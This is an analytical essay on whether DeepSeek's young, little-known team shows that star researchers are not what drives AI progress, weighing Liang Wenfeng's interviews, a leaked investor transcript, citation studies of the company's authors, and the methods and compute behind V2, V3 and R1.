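# DeepSeek's young team as evidence on whether star talent drives AI progress

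## What Liang Wenfeng said about hiring, and the argument drawn from it

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. It builds large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and publishes them for anyone to download. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 out of High-Flyer, the hedge fund he already ran, which uses mathematical models to choose its trades. Yu Lili (于丽丽, 2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, reported that the fund supplied research money, some of the first staff and a large stock of chips. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that the company's first round of outside funding, which closed in June 2026, raised $7 billion.

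DeepSeek became famous for two models, V3 and R1. It released V3, a general-purpose model, on 26 December 2024 (Jiang, *China’s AI disrupter DeepSeek bets on low-key team of ‘young geniuses’*). On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. The press article *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* reports that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several measures of mathematics and reasoning in DeepSeek's own tests. Zegart and Johnston (2025) wrote in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* that the company had upended conventional wisdom about AI innovation.

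Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test or run AI models, usually counted in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. In 2024, Liang guessed that the best Chinese work trailed the best in the world by a factor of two in model design and training, and perhaps by another factor of two in how much it learned from its data. Together, these gaps would mean using four times the compute for the same result. A laboratory that eliminates the need for that extra compute by finding better methods has made algorithmic progress, even if it buys no chips.

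A star researcher here means someone who already has a reputation when hired, based on known results, senior posts and many citations. Reputation is different from ability, which is how good a researcher is at finding and carrying out useful ideas. A doctoral student may have a lot of ability but no reputation.

### The interviews of 2023 and 2024

Liang rarely talks to the press. Most of what outsiders know about his hiring comes from two long interviews with Waves (暗涌), a Chinese business outlet under the media brand 36Kr.

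In an interview in May 2023, the month High-Flyer announced DeepSeek's name, Yu told Liang that some investors thought the right people for this work might exist only in laboratories such as OpenAI's or Facebook's. She asked whether he would go abroad to poach them. Liang replied that experienced people are the right choice for short-term goals, but that over the long term experience matters less than basic ability, creativity and love of the work. By that measure, he said, China had plenty of suitable candidates.

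Liang said that High-Flyer hires for ability rather than experience, and that its core technical posts go mainly to new graduates and people one or two years out of university. His reason was that an experienced person will say at once how to do something, while an inexperienced one has to work it out again and may find a solution that better suits the present situation. His remark about core posts described High-Flyer, the hedge fund, when DeepSeek had only just assembled its initial team and was still borrowing High-Flyer staff. Burleigh (2025), in *DeepSeek’s CEO came out of nowhere to challenge Jensen Huang*, nonetheless took the passage as an account of how DeepSeek picks its candidates, under a headline that credited the company's success to "Gen Z new hires". That goes a step beyond what Liang said, though it is a natural reading because the two companies share a founder and a hiring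 philosophy.

Liang also hedged more than his later admirers did. He told Yu that High-Flyer does not deliberately avoid experienced people. His main example came from sales, not research. The fund's two chief salespeople were new to the industry, one from the German machinery trade and one from writing software for a brokerage, and they got nothing done in their first year. He said rivals had copied the hiring rule and failed because it does not work without a matching culture and management style. Xinmin Weekly (2025) described an unwritten rule at DeepSeek that is stricter than anything in the interview: the company rejects anyone with more than eight years' experience and takes people with more than five only if they are exceptional.

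The second interview, in July 2024, followed the release of V2, the predecessor of V3. V2's low price had set off a price war among Chinese AI companies. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated English translation of the interview, opens with praise for V2 from abroad, including a remark by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, that DeepSeek had "hired a group of unfathomable geniuses". Clark's original praise was for a particular kind of low-level engineer. In his newsletter, Clark (2024), *Import AI 372*, noted that DeepSeek had written its own fast routines in CUDA, Nvidia's notoriously difficult software for programming its chips, and joked that the company had managed to hire some of those "inscrutable wizards who can deeply understand CUDA". The Chinese version left out CUDA and turned the wizards into a whole team of mysterious prodigies, and Waves asked Liang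 about that team.

Liang said there were none. The people behind V2 were new graduates of top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and some young people who had graduated only a few years earlier. Waves then asked about the many Chinese companies trying to hire from overseas. Liang answered that the V2 team was all local, with nobody who had come back from abroad. He said the world's top 50 people in the field might not be in China, but perhaps DeepSeek could produce such people itself.

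Translations of his first answer differ slightly, in ways that matter when it is used as evidence. Yao (姚, 2026) quotes the Chinese in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*.

- On whether there are any prodigies, the Chinese is a flat denial, as is ChinaTalk's "There are no wizards". Cosmia Nebula's translation, published together with the 2023 interview, has "There weren't a lot of deep wizards", which leaves room for a few.
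- On who the staff are, the Chinese has "all" where ChinaTalk has "mostly". It also describes the doctoral students as interns, a word missing from both English versions, so some of the people Liang was crediting with V2 had not yet taken a permanent job anywhere.
- In the 2023 interview, Nebula has "basic ability" where Burleigh has "basic skills". The Chinese term (基础能力) is closer to ability, and a reader of the English press could easily come away thinking that Liang asks for less than he does.

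Liang also said that DeepSeek worked entirely from the bottom up. Nobody assigned roles in advance, he said, people with a problem pulled in colleagues to discuss it, and management moved resources towards an idea once it showed promise. Researchers could use chips from the training cluster at any time without approval, and had no departments to negotiate with. Nebula's version adds that there was no cap on how many chips they could use, while ChinaTalk's mentions only access.

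All of these statements come from a founder describing his own company to a single outlet. Neither interview includes a staff list or figures on where employees were hired from. Liang also had an incentive to say these things, since a company that recruits from universities benefits if students believe it will give them important work and leave them alone, though that is no reason to think he was lying. His statement about returnees is specific enough to check against the V2 paper's author list, but it covers only V2, because he made it months before V3 and R1 existed.

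### The transcript of 2026

A third statement, which surfaced in July 2026, is less reliable. It comes from a 42-page Chinese PDF that spread online as the record of a closed meeting between Liang and investors. According to Yao, the file dates the recording to 20 May and the write-up to 16 July 2026. According to a note in the file, speech-recognition software transcribed about 3 hours and 44 minutes of audio, an AI system then tidied the text, and the speakers are not marked. Yao searched for the audio and found no public copy.

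The technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), printed the text with a similar warning. In the text, Liang tells the investors that DeepSeek started with little money, few chips and no name, and that its people were no better than those at other companies. He calls them "a group of very ordinary people", even a random group, and says he was just a university graduate himself, and not from the very top university. He adds that the story he likes is one in which ordinary people, rather than geniuses, do something extraordinary.

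How far can anyone rely on this?

- DeepSeek has not confirmed the document. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, reported as much on 26 July, and EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* still described it as unconfirmed in October.
- The Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily* obtained a record of the meeting. Its reporters, Li and Wen (李 and 温, 2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, wrote that investors in DeepSeek had verified both that the meeting took place in May and that the content was genuine. They did not name the investors, and DeepSeek had not answered their questions when they published.
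- Bloomberg had not verified the posts. But Fan and Li learned from people familiar with the matter that DeepSeek had suspended a second funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors.

腾讯科技 (Tencent Tech) also published *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, a lightly edited collection of 118 remarks from the meeting. It includes the remarks about "very ordinary people" and the "random" group in nearly the same words. This is weaker corroboration than it might be, because both texts could come from the same file.

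The meeting very probably happened, and Liang very probably said something close to this. The exact wording is less certain, because the text went through a speech recogniser and an AI editor. Yao cautions that the better a document fits a man's public image, the less readers doubt it, and this one fitted so well that people recognised Liang in it before anyone had produced a recording. Even if every word is accurate, Liang presented the passage as a story he likes, and he was telling potential investors how he wants people to see the company.

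### The argument

By early 2025 commentators were drawing a general lesson from the earlier interviews. Xinmin Weekly argued that Liang had not poached engineers from big companies or from abroad, that nearly everyone on the team had studied and worked in China, and that this broke the formula in which Silicon Valley geniuses lead the frontier of AI. The experts in Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* (2025) predicted only that the company's success could encourage more students to look for opportunities at home.

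Few people who make the larger argument write out its steps. Set out in full, it goes roughly like this:

1. The team that built DeepSeek's models had no star researchers.
2. That team produced large algorithmic gains.
3. DeepSeek's compute does not explain those gains.
4. What happened at this one company tells us about AI research in general.

*Therefore* star talent is not what drives AI progress.

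Premise 1 rests mostly on Liang's word. It is a claim about reputation, so it would be true even of a brilliant team if its members were unknown. It also has to be true of the people who built V3 and R1, the models that made the case famous, but Liang's most specific statement was about V2.

Premise 2 is about where the methods came from. The argument has force only if a good part of the improvement came from DeepSeek's own ideas. If the team had reached a good result cheaply by applying other people's published ideas, that would show that following is easier than leading, which hardly anyone disputes.

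The argument also depends on the claim about compute in premise 3. If DeepSeek had far more chips than its rivals believed, the team would still have had no stars and the models would still be good. But the case would show only that a laboratory with enough hardware can do without famous people, perhaps because it has the compute to try many ideas and keep the few that work. The relevant compute therefore includes research compute, which a laboratory uses for experiments, as well as the compute for the final training run that produces the released model.

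How strong premise 4 needs to be depends on the conclusion. A single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that *no* laboratory can make large algorithmic gains without stars, whether or not DeepSeek is typical. But the conclusion that star talent is "not what drives AI progress" is a claim about the whole field. One company could succeed without stars while well-known people elsewhere still developed most of the important methods, including ones the company itself used.

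People draw two different conclusions from the case, often without noticing that they have moved from one to the other. The first is that a laboratory can reach the frontier without stars, using researchers nobody has heard of. This is already a strong claim, and the four premises could support it if they are true. The second is stronger. It holds that individual ability matters little, so any reasonably trained group with the right organisation would have done as well. The premises cannot support this conclusion, because none of them is about how able the researchers were. To reach it, someone would have to replace premise 1 with the claim that DeepSeek's people were no more capable than average.

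The press coverage does not consistently distinguish the two. Jiang called the recruits "young geniuses". Xinmin Weekly declared the genius formula broken, but then concluded that China has no shortage of geniuses and lacks only the environment to bring them out. That conclusion is about undiscovered ability, and it is consistent with the idea that ability matters.

Liang's position in the two interviews is much closer to that theory than to the stronger conclusion. He said he selects for ability. He told Waves in 2024 that top talent in China is underestimated because there is too little serious innovation for anyone to recognise it, and that DeepSeek attracts such people by working on the hardest problems. In the same interview he said that Chinese innovation lacks confidence and the knowledge of how to organise "high-density talent", meaning a team with a large share of very able people.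 The only support he offers for the view that ability matters little is the "random" group of ordinary people in the 2026 transcript, and even that transcript gives mixed support. In Tencent Tech's version he says that an advantage in talent comes from how a company organises and motivates its people, not from their being cleverer than the competition's. He then explains that putting clever people together does not by itself make them cooperate, so he seems to assume that the company already has clever people.

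A team without stars may still depend heavily on a few of its members. Liang's descriptions of his recruits don't show whether DeepSeek's team did. Twenty unknown graduates could share the important work evenly, or two of them could do nearly all of it.

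## Whether the researchers were inexperienced or only little known

Descriptions of DeepSeek's "young team" conflate the researchers' age, experience, fame, and ability. Premise 1, that the team had no star researchers, is only about fame, but the other three affect what anyone can conclude from it.

Zhenda Xie, who now works on pre-training at DeepSeek, was an experienced researcher when he joined the company, though probably little known outside computer vision. A CV he wrote before joining describes a final-year doctoral student at Tsinghua University who had never held a permanent job. But according to his own page, he had spent the five years to 2023 as a research intern at Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. The computer science bibliography dblp lists him as first author of SimMIM, a method that trains a model on images by hiding parts of them, which he and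 his colleagues presented in 2022 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

According to KrASIA, a business news site that translated a report from 36Kr, three doctoral interns at DeepSeek were core authors on DeepSeekMath, the company's paper on mathematical reasoning.

### What the author lists show

Zegart and Johnston made the fullest attempt to measure the team, in a joint project of two Stanford University institutes, the Hoover Institution and the institute for human-centred AI. They took the 223 names on DeepSeek's first five main papers, from DeepSeek LLM in January 2024 to R1 a year later, and found profiles for 211 of them in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly publications. Thirty-one people, whom Zegart and Johnston call the Key Team, are named on all five papers.

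They then compared the DeepSeek researchers' citation counts with those of the people listed as authors on OpenAI's o1 system card, which describes OpenAI's safety testing of o1. They concluded that DeepSeek's talent was "not so green after all".

| Group | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, all 211 matched authors | 249 | 1,059 |
| DeepSeek, Key Team of 31 | 501 | 1,554 |
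| OpenAI, 265 authors of the o1 system card | 338 | 4,403 |

The median is the citation count of the person in the middle of the list, while a few highly cited people can pull up the mean. If nine researchers have 300 citations each and a tenth has 40,000, the median is 300 and the mean is 4,270. OpenAI's mean is 13 times its median, while DeepSeek's is about four times its median and the Key Team's about three. So people with enormous citation counts raise OpenAI's mean much more than DeepSeek's. Zegart and Johnston take the pattern as a sign that experience was spread evenly across DeepSeek's team. It is also decent evidence for premise 1, because the people who pull the mean so far above the median are the ones with big reputations.

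The claim that DeepSeek's central people were better established than OpenAI's is weaker. It rests on comparing a core of 31 with everyone on OpenAI's list. If you compare the full lists, OpenAI has the higher median. DeepSeek's full list also includes people who weren't researchers. The V3 paper lists 197 authors, of whom 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business or compliance.

Zegart and Johnston collected their citation data in February 2025, when other researchers had already been citing DeepSeek's own papers for a year. A citation of a paper counts for all its authors, so each member of the Key Team gets the citations of all five papers. Part of the Key Team's lead over its colleagues therefore comes from how Zegart and Johnston defined the team. To find out how established its members were when DeepSeek hired them, one would have to count only their earlier citations.

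In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published Johnston and Zegart's update, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, which adds the papers on V3.2 and V4 and brings the number of authors to 356. The median citation count for the whole pool had risen from 249 to 681. Johnston and Zegart attribute the rise partly to how quickly the field absorbed DeepSeek's 2025 work. The researchers became more cited because DeepSeek succeeded, so the increase is weak evidence of how established they were beforehand.

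The update reports that the Key Team's median rose "from roughly 700 to 1,200", but the 2025 study put the earlier figure at 501. A change of members should not be the reason, since anyone who co-wrote all seven papers also co-wrote the first five. Johnston and Zegart mention a stricter rule for including authors, and they may also have recounted the earlier citations from revised OpenAlex profiles. Either could explain the difference, but this is a guess.

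On where people had worked and studied, the two counts agree closely. In 2025, 111 of the 201 authors with known affiliations (55 percent) had only ever had Chinese ones, and 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point. In 2026 the China-only group was 145 of 271, or 53.5 percent. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*, drew the lesson that human capital, "not just hardware or algorithms", plays a crucial role in competition between countries. That may well be right, but a count of authors can't establish it. They had no data on DeepSeek's hardware to weigh against the people. (The same brief gives the share of authors with any Chinese affiliation as 89 percent, where the full study has 197 of 201, which is 98 percent. The brief seems to contain a slip.)

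### Mistaken identities

More basically, these figures include some people who are not DeepSeek researchers. OpenAlex has to match publications to people, which is hard with Chinese names because many different names look identical in Latin letters. When it puts two people in one profile, the study treats them as one researcher with both careers.

Zegart and Johnston appear to have confused DeepSeek's Zhenda Xie with a physicist of the same name. They give him eight years in the United States, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and at Optica, an American optics society. His own page lists a first degree from the University of Science and Technology of China in 2018 and a doctorate from Tsinghua in 2023, with no time in the United States. *Harnessing high-dimensional hyperentanglement through a biphoton frequency comb* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2015) reported an experiment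 with entangled photons, and its first author, the physicist, worked at UCLA and Columbia University. DeepSeek's Xie was then three years away from his first degree. The computer science bibliography dblp also mixes up the two men, listing a paper on quantum cryptography by drone near SimMIM, a computer vision paper by DeepSeek's Xie.

Minghua Zhang is probably another case of mistaken identity. Zegart and Johnston count a DeepSeek author of that name among the most influential people in their sample, with more than a decade at Stony Brook University in New York State. The Minghua Zhang at Stony Brook is a climate scientist who arrived in 1988 and became dean of its school of marine and atmospheric sciences. He is very unlikely to have also worked on language models in Hangzhou.

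Xie and Zhang matter more than two names out of 211 normally would. Zegart and Johnston found only nine authors who had spent five years or more in the United States, and used them to argue that American research had incubated talent for China. They name three of the nine. Two are Xie and Zhang, and the third is listed only as "B. Zhang", which isn't enough to identify the person.

Their list of American institutions also looks odd for a company that makes chatbots. It includes Pfizer, Amgen, the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston and Boston Children's Hospital, which they give as somebody's current affiliation. Some DeepSeek staff may have come from medical research, but a few wrong matches would be a simpler explanation.

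How bad is it in the Key Team, the group that matters most? Zegart and Johnston give eight of its members an American affiliation. College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?* looked up DeepSeek authors in their public profiles, and its findings cover six of the eight:

| Key Team member | American link in the study | Education in public profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | Several moves between China and the US | Zhejiang University |
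| Zhenda Xie | UCLA, Optica | University of Science and Technology of China, Tsinghua |
| Daya Guo | Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute | Sun Yat-sen University, jointly with Microsoft Research Asia |
| Qihao Zhu | Carnegie Mellon University | Peking University |
| Zhihong Shao | University of Michigan | Beihang University, Tsinghua |
| Peiyi Wang | Boston College | Tianjin University, Peking University |

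All six studied in China. Their profiles mostly record degrees, so they don't rule out a few months abroad as a visitor, and College Towns found one former DeepSeek contributor who had visited Stanford as a doctoral student. But a visit to Michigan during a Tsinghua doctorate would not amount to an American career. OpenAlex may also have the right employer for Guo but the wrong country. Zegart and Johnston place him at Microsoft Research in Britain, while his profile places him in a joint programme with Microsoft's Asian laboratory.

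A false match can add a foreign university and a few thousand citations to someone's record but can't remove any, so the real team was probably more local and less cited than the study reports. False matches also cast doubt on the finding that authors with American experience were the most accomplished, with a mean of 4,108 citations in the 2026 update. If OpenAlex matches a recent graduate to a senior scientist in California, the graduate gains both the American experience and the citations. There are also errors in the other direction, because OpenAlex only records affiliations printed on publications and would miss a foreign master's degree if the student published nothing there.

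Publication counts support the same conclusion. The median member of the Key Team supposedly had 51 publications, which is hard to believe when several members had only just finished their doctorates or had not yet done so.

The study's 49 people with American ties are therefore weak evidence against Liang's claim that the V2 team was all local. The figure also covers all five papers, not just V2. College Towns traced the education of 12 of R1's 18 core contributors, and all 12 had studied in China, though one earned his doctorate in Hong Kong. It also found two researchers with foreign doctorates, Zizheng Pan from Monash University in Australia and Xingchao Liu from the University of Texas at Austin, but both were credited on VL2, a separate model that handles images as well as text. Nobody has published a person-by-person check of the V2 paper's 156 authors, but what is known fits Liang's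 account better than the study's.

This evidence mostly supports premise 1 on reputation, but "no stars" is too strong, because the definition of a star is imprecise and some of the team came close to meeting it. Yu Wu, a core contributor to R1, had been a senior researcher at Microsoft Research Asia and had helped develop WavLM, an award-winning speech model. Speech specialists would have known that work, as vision specialists would have known Xie's. Neither was as well known as the researchers some investors thought Liang would have to find at OpenAI or Facebook.

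### How DeepSeek chose its people

None of this shows that the researchers were ordinary. DeepSeek had few famous people because it didn't look for them, and the qualities it looked for were hard to find.

In KrASIA's report, a headhunter described much the same limit on experience as Xinmin Weekly did. People who had worked with the company said that competition results weighed heavily and that anything below a gold medal usually ruled a candidate out. The report also describes one team member's résumé, which had circulated online and listed a degree from Peking University, three gold medals from the International Collegiate Programming Contest, and six research papers, most of them in leading venues. Few people outside programming contests would recognise someone with this record, but AI laboratories would want to interview them.

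A former intern gave a similar account to Yang (杨, 2026), who interviewed him for the *China Newsweek* article *再次炸场，梁文锋的克制与代价* and refers to him by the pseudonym Chi Yu. Chi was a first-year doctoral student when he joined in July 2023, after three interviews and an online written test that he remembered as very hard. He thought nobody who got through it could be weak. He specialized in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and DeepSeek had no one working on it. Liang asked Chi to teach him. Chi then built by himself the first version of the company's software for training language models with reinforcement learning, and Liang later assigned more researchers to it.

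One intern had no industry experience, but calling him "inexperienced" is quite misleading because he was the company's leading expert on a method that R1 would later depend on. The word fits some of his colleagues better. KrASIA reports that many recruits had never trained a model or studied computer science, among them a physicist who taught himself.

DeepSeek also paid well, though its exact salaries are not public. An insider told 36Kr that they matched and often exceeded ByteDance's offers to research staff. Yang reports that job advertisements in early 2025 offered up to a million yuan a year (about $140,000) for core research posts, and 500 to 1,000 yuan a day for interns. College Towns quotes an allegation that promising candidates could get more than $1.3 million. The advertised salaries are better evidence of typical pay, though DeepSeek could also have made a few exceptional offers.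 Either way, it was not relying on cheap graduates whom nobody else wanted.

The hiring drive of 2026 shows the same preferences on a larger scale. Yan (闫, 2026) reported in *梁文锋不需要天才* ("Liang Wenfeng doesn't need geniuses"), an article for the magazine *China Entrepreneur*, that DeepSeek advertised 33 posts on 25 June and planned to at least double every department. A team leader wrote on social media that outstanding pupils who had just sat the university entrance exam could apply for internships. Experienced candidates struggled to get in. One told Yan that he knew at least five people from big technology companies who had interviewed without getting an offer. Another reached the third round and heard that there was nothing wrong with him, but the company wanted the best.

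The best-known candidate DeepSeek rejected was Li Bojie, 34, who had a doctorate from a joint programme with Microsoft Research Asia and was in the first intake of Huawei's "Genius Youth" scheme for elite recruits. He passed the written test and the first interview. In the second, by his account, a much younger interviewer dismissed his answer about reducing errors in AI agents as research rather than engineering, then accused him of copying code from another screen. Li ended the interview and complained publicly. He had offers from several of DeepSeek's competitors. A recruiter told Yan that DeepSeek gives no credit for a distinguished CV and may even regard long experience as baggage.

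Rejected candidates are biased witnesses, and in 2026 DeepSeek was famous and could be as selective as it liked, so the episode can't show how it hired the people who built V3 and R1. Chi's memories and the 36Kr report are better evidence of that, and they suggest that the company selected strictly from the start.

DeepSeek's success is weak evidence for the stronger conclusion that individual ability matters little. Its researchers were far from a random sample of trained engineers. Contest medals and written tests don't directly measure research ability, because they don't test whether someone can find a problem to work on. But some of these researchers had already done good research, and the rest had passed a selection process that rejects most applicants.

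It is much harder to say whether they were *more* able than the staff of rival laboratories, because ByteDance, Tencent and the others recruit at the same universities. A graduate student in AI at Tsinghua told Yan that nearly all of the 12 people in his laboratory had gone to large technology companies, mostly into jobs outside research. Liang reportedly told investors that his people were no better than those elsewhere. He may have been comparing them with the staff of these companies, and if so he could be right. In that case, something besides the ability of its recruits must help explain DeepSeek's lead over its Chinese rivals.

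## How much of the efficiency came from new methods, and how much from compute

DeepSeek built its reputation for efficiency with V2. The V2 paper reported that the model cost 42.5 percent less to train than DeepSeek 67B, its earlier large model, and that its cache, the memory where a model keeps intermediate results while it generates text, was 93.3 percent smaller. Most of these savings came from two changes to the model's design, which DeepSeek kept in V3. Premise 2 depends on to what extent those changes were DeepSeek's own ideas, and premise 3 depends on how much compute it took to find them.

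### How the methods work, and whose they were

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each new token, it uses a mechanism called attention to draw information from all the earlier ones. Each layer of the model has many attention "heads" that run in parallel, and each head needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. The key determines how relevant the token is, and the value holds the information to take from it. Recomputing these lists at every step would be slow, so the model stores them in a cache. With long texts and many users, the cache fills the chips' memory.

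DeepSeek's answer was multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed version. The settings in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) show how much this saves:

1. With standard attention, each of V3's 128 heads would store a key and a value of 128 numbers each. That makes 128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer.
2. V3 instead takes the 7,168 numbers that represent the token at that layer and multiplies them by a learned matrix, which reduces them to 512.
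3. It stores those 512 numbers and another 64 that carry the token's position, 576 in all.
4. When the heads need their keys and values, other learned matrices rebuild them from the 512.

The result is less than 2 percent of the standard cache. The 93.3 percent in the V2 paper comes from comparing V2 with a real earlier model that also differed in other ways, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the attention method.

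DeepSeek invented this method, and a team spent months getting it to work. Google researchers had already published simpler ways to shrink the cache, and Meta's Llama models used one of them, so an AI researcher quoted in ChinaTalk's translation went too far in saying that hardly anyone had successfully modified attention since its invention, let alone at scale.

The second change, a mixture of experts, has a longer history. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter (a number that training adjusts) to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. All but the first three of V3's 61 layers have 256 such experts, plus one that every token passes through. For each token, a router scores the 256 experts and selects the eight with the highest scores. As a result, V3 uses only 37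 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or 5.5 percent, on any one token.

Google had used a mixture-of-experts design for translation in 2020, and the French company Mistral used one in its Mixtral model, as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out in arguing that V3's architecture did not appear suddenly. DeepSeek's contribution was to use smaller, more numerous experts and to have some of them process every token. It also found a better way to spread work among the experts. Routers tend to overuse a few experts, and developers usually correct this with a penalty during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead slightly lowers an expert's routing score when it is overloaded and raises it when it is underused. In a test on a 229-billion-parameter model, this raised the score on a programming benchmark from 40.2 to 46.3 but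 lowered the score on a general knowledge test by about a point.

V3 also gained from engineering. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time than the usual 16-bit ones. Others had researched this, but DeepSeek was the first to show that it worked on a model this large. Its engineers also arranged the training so that chips exchanged data while calculating, and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. Clark had joked about this kind of low-level skill.

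R1 used V3's design and changed the training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the team took the V3 base model and gave it problems whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics questions with a definite result or programming tasks with test cases. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. A program scored them, and training then made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, using this formula:

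*adjustment = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group*

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets an adjusted score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. DeepSeek used this method, without examples of good reasoning, to train an experimental version called R1-Zero. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for secondary school pupils, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its answers grew longer as it checked and revised its work. The answers were also hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 itself DeepSeek added several thousand readable examples and further rounds of training.

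The formula came from DeepSeekMath, the paper with three doctoral interns among its core authors. The formula simplified an older OpenAI method that needs a second network to estimate how well an attempt should do. DeepSeek used the group's average score instead. The larger discovery, that reinforcement learning could improve a language model's reasoning so much, was public by September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1 without explaining how it had trained the model.

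In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei called R1 much less interesting than V3 as innovation and said it essentially replicated OpenAI's o1. A LessWrong commenter on the essay asked whether he was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, which the team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning test thought more important than R1. Both have a point. DeepSeek had to work out its own recipe because OpenAI had kept its recipe secret, but knowing that one existed removes much of a laboratory's doubt about where to use its chips.

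Premise 2 is therefore true in a moderate form. DeepSeek invented one important method, substantially improved another, and worked out and published a way to do a third, which OpenAI had already shown to be possible. Liang told Waves that V2 was quite ordinary among the innovations that appear every day in the United States, and that it surprised people because a Chinese company had made it.

### What V3 cost, and compared with what

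DeepSeek calculated V3's widely cited training cost of about $5.6 million by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours it reported by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market.

The number of operations is also easy to estimate. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens:

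6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Dividing this by the 2.664 million hours of the main training phase gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is about a third of the H800's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, a normal rate for a large training run, so the reported hours are believable if the number of tokens is right. Amodei accepted the reported cost, though he noted that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the amount of training data.

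The $5.6 million covers only the final training run. DeepSeek's report expressly excludes earlier research and the experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries, and it counts the chips at a notional rent rather than their purchase price. It probably omits the cost of training the R1-series model whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into V3, because the final stage of V3's training took only 5,000 chip-hours. R1's reported cost of $294,000, for 147,000 chip-hours, likewise excludes the cost of V3 and of preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

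V3's $5.6 million training run is usually compared with that of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, five months before V3. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100-hours of training, 11 times V3's total. In DeepSeek's own tests, the V3 base model scored higher than Llama on most benchmarks, including a mathematics test (61.6 to 49.0), though Llama was marginally better at predicting ordinary text.

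Some saving was to be expected, because training gets cheaper every year. Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year, counting both better hardware and better methods. Over five months, that is a factor of 4^(5/12), or about 1.8. Even a sixfold annual fall would give a factor of only 2.1. The trend leaves a factor of five or six unexplained.

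But Llama is a favorable baseline for DeepSeek. Meta built a dense model, which uses all 405 billion parameters on every token. That is also 11 times the 37 billion that V3 uses, so one would expect a gap in chip-hours about this large from the mixture of experts alone. DeepSeek deserves credit for making that design work so well at this size, but the basic idea was years old, and part of DeepSeek's apparent lead reflects Meta's decision not to use it.

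Amodei compared V3 with his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he said had cost "a few $10M's" to train. He reasoned that a year or so of normal progress should make a model of equal quality three or four times cheaper to train. V3 was worse than Sonnet, and he estimated that the gap was equivalent to a factor of about two in training compute, so it would have been "totally normal" for V3 to cost eight times less. He concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

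His arithmetic is a little harsh on DeepSeek because it counts too much time. The three- to fourfold figure fits the 9 to 12 months between Sonnet's training and his essay, but V3 was trained before the essay, and he put the gap between the two models at 7 to 10 months. Over that period, a fourfold annual trend would cut costs by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2. Allowing for V3's lower quality doubles this factor to between 4.5 and 6.3. He gave no exact cost for Sonnet, so the table assumes $30 million.

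| Baseline for V3 | Actual saving | Saving expected from a fourfold annual trend | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11-fold | 1.8-fold | about 6-fold |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by Amodei's reckoning | 5.4-fold | 8-fold | nothing |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7 to 10 months earlier | 5.4-fold | 4.5- to 6.3-fold | almost nothing |

DeepSeek's team looks extraordinary when the baseline is Llama, and about as good as a leading American laboratory when it is Sonnet. Sonnet is the better baseline for this argument because it was closer to the state of the art. But Amodei is hardly neutral, since he runs a competitor and argues in the essay for stricter controls on chip exports to China, and nobody outside Anthropic can check the cost he gives.

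Staying on trend was still an achievement, because laboratories full of well-known researchers set the trend by continuing to find improvements. DeepSeek's little-known team kept up with them, though it had the advantage of reading what others had published. Amodei called V3's innovations genuine and impressive, and the people behind them "very talented engineers".

### How many chips DeepSeek had

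The final training run used 2,048 H800s for less than two months. DeepSeek's total stock of chips was much larger, and it matters more for premise 3 because it supplies the compute for research.

By 2023 High-Flyer had 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and ChinaTalk's translation describes it as the only company outside the big technology firms with so many. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H800, but 10,000 of them running for a year could do about ten times the work of V3's final training run. The V3 paper lists about 150 authors who were neither data labellers nor business staff. High-Flyer had about 67 A100s for each of them, plus any newer chips, and few academic researchers have anywhere near that many.

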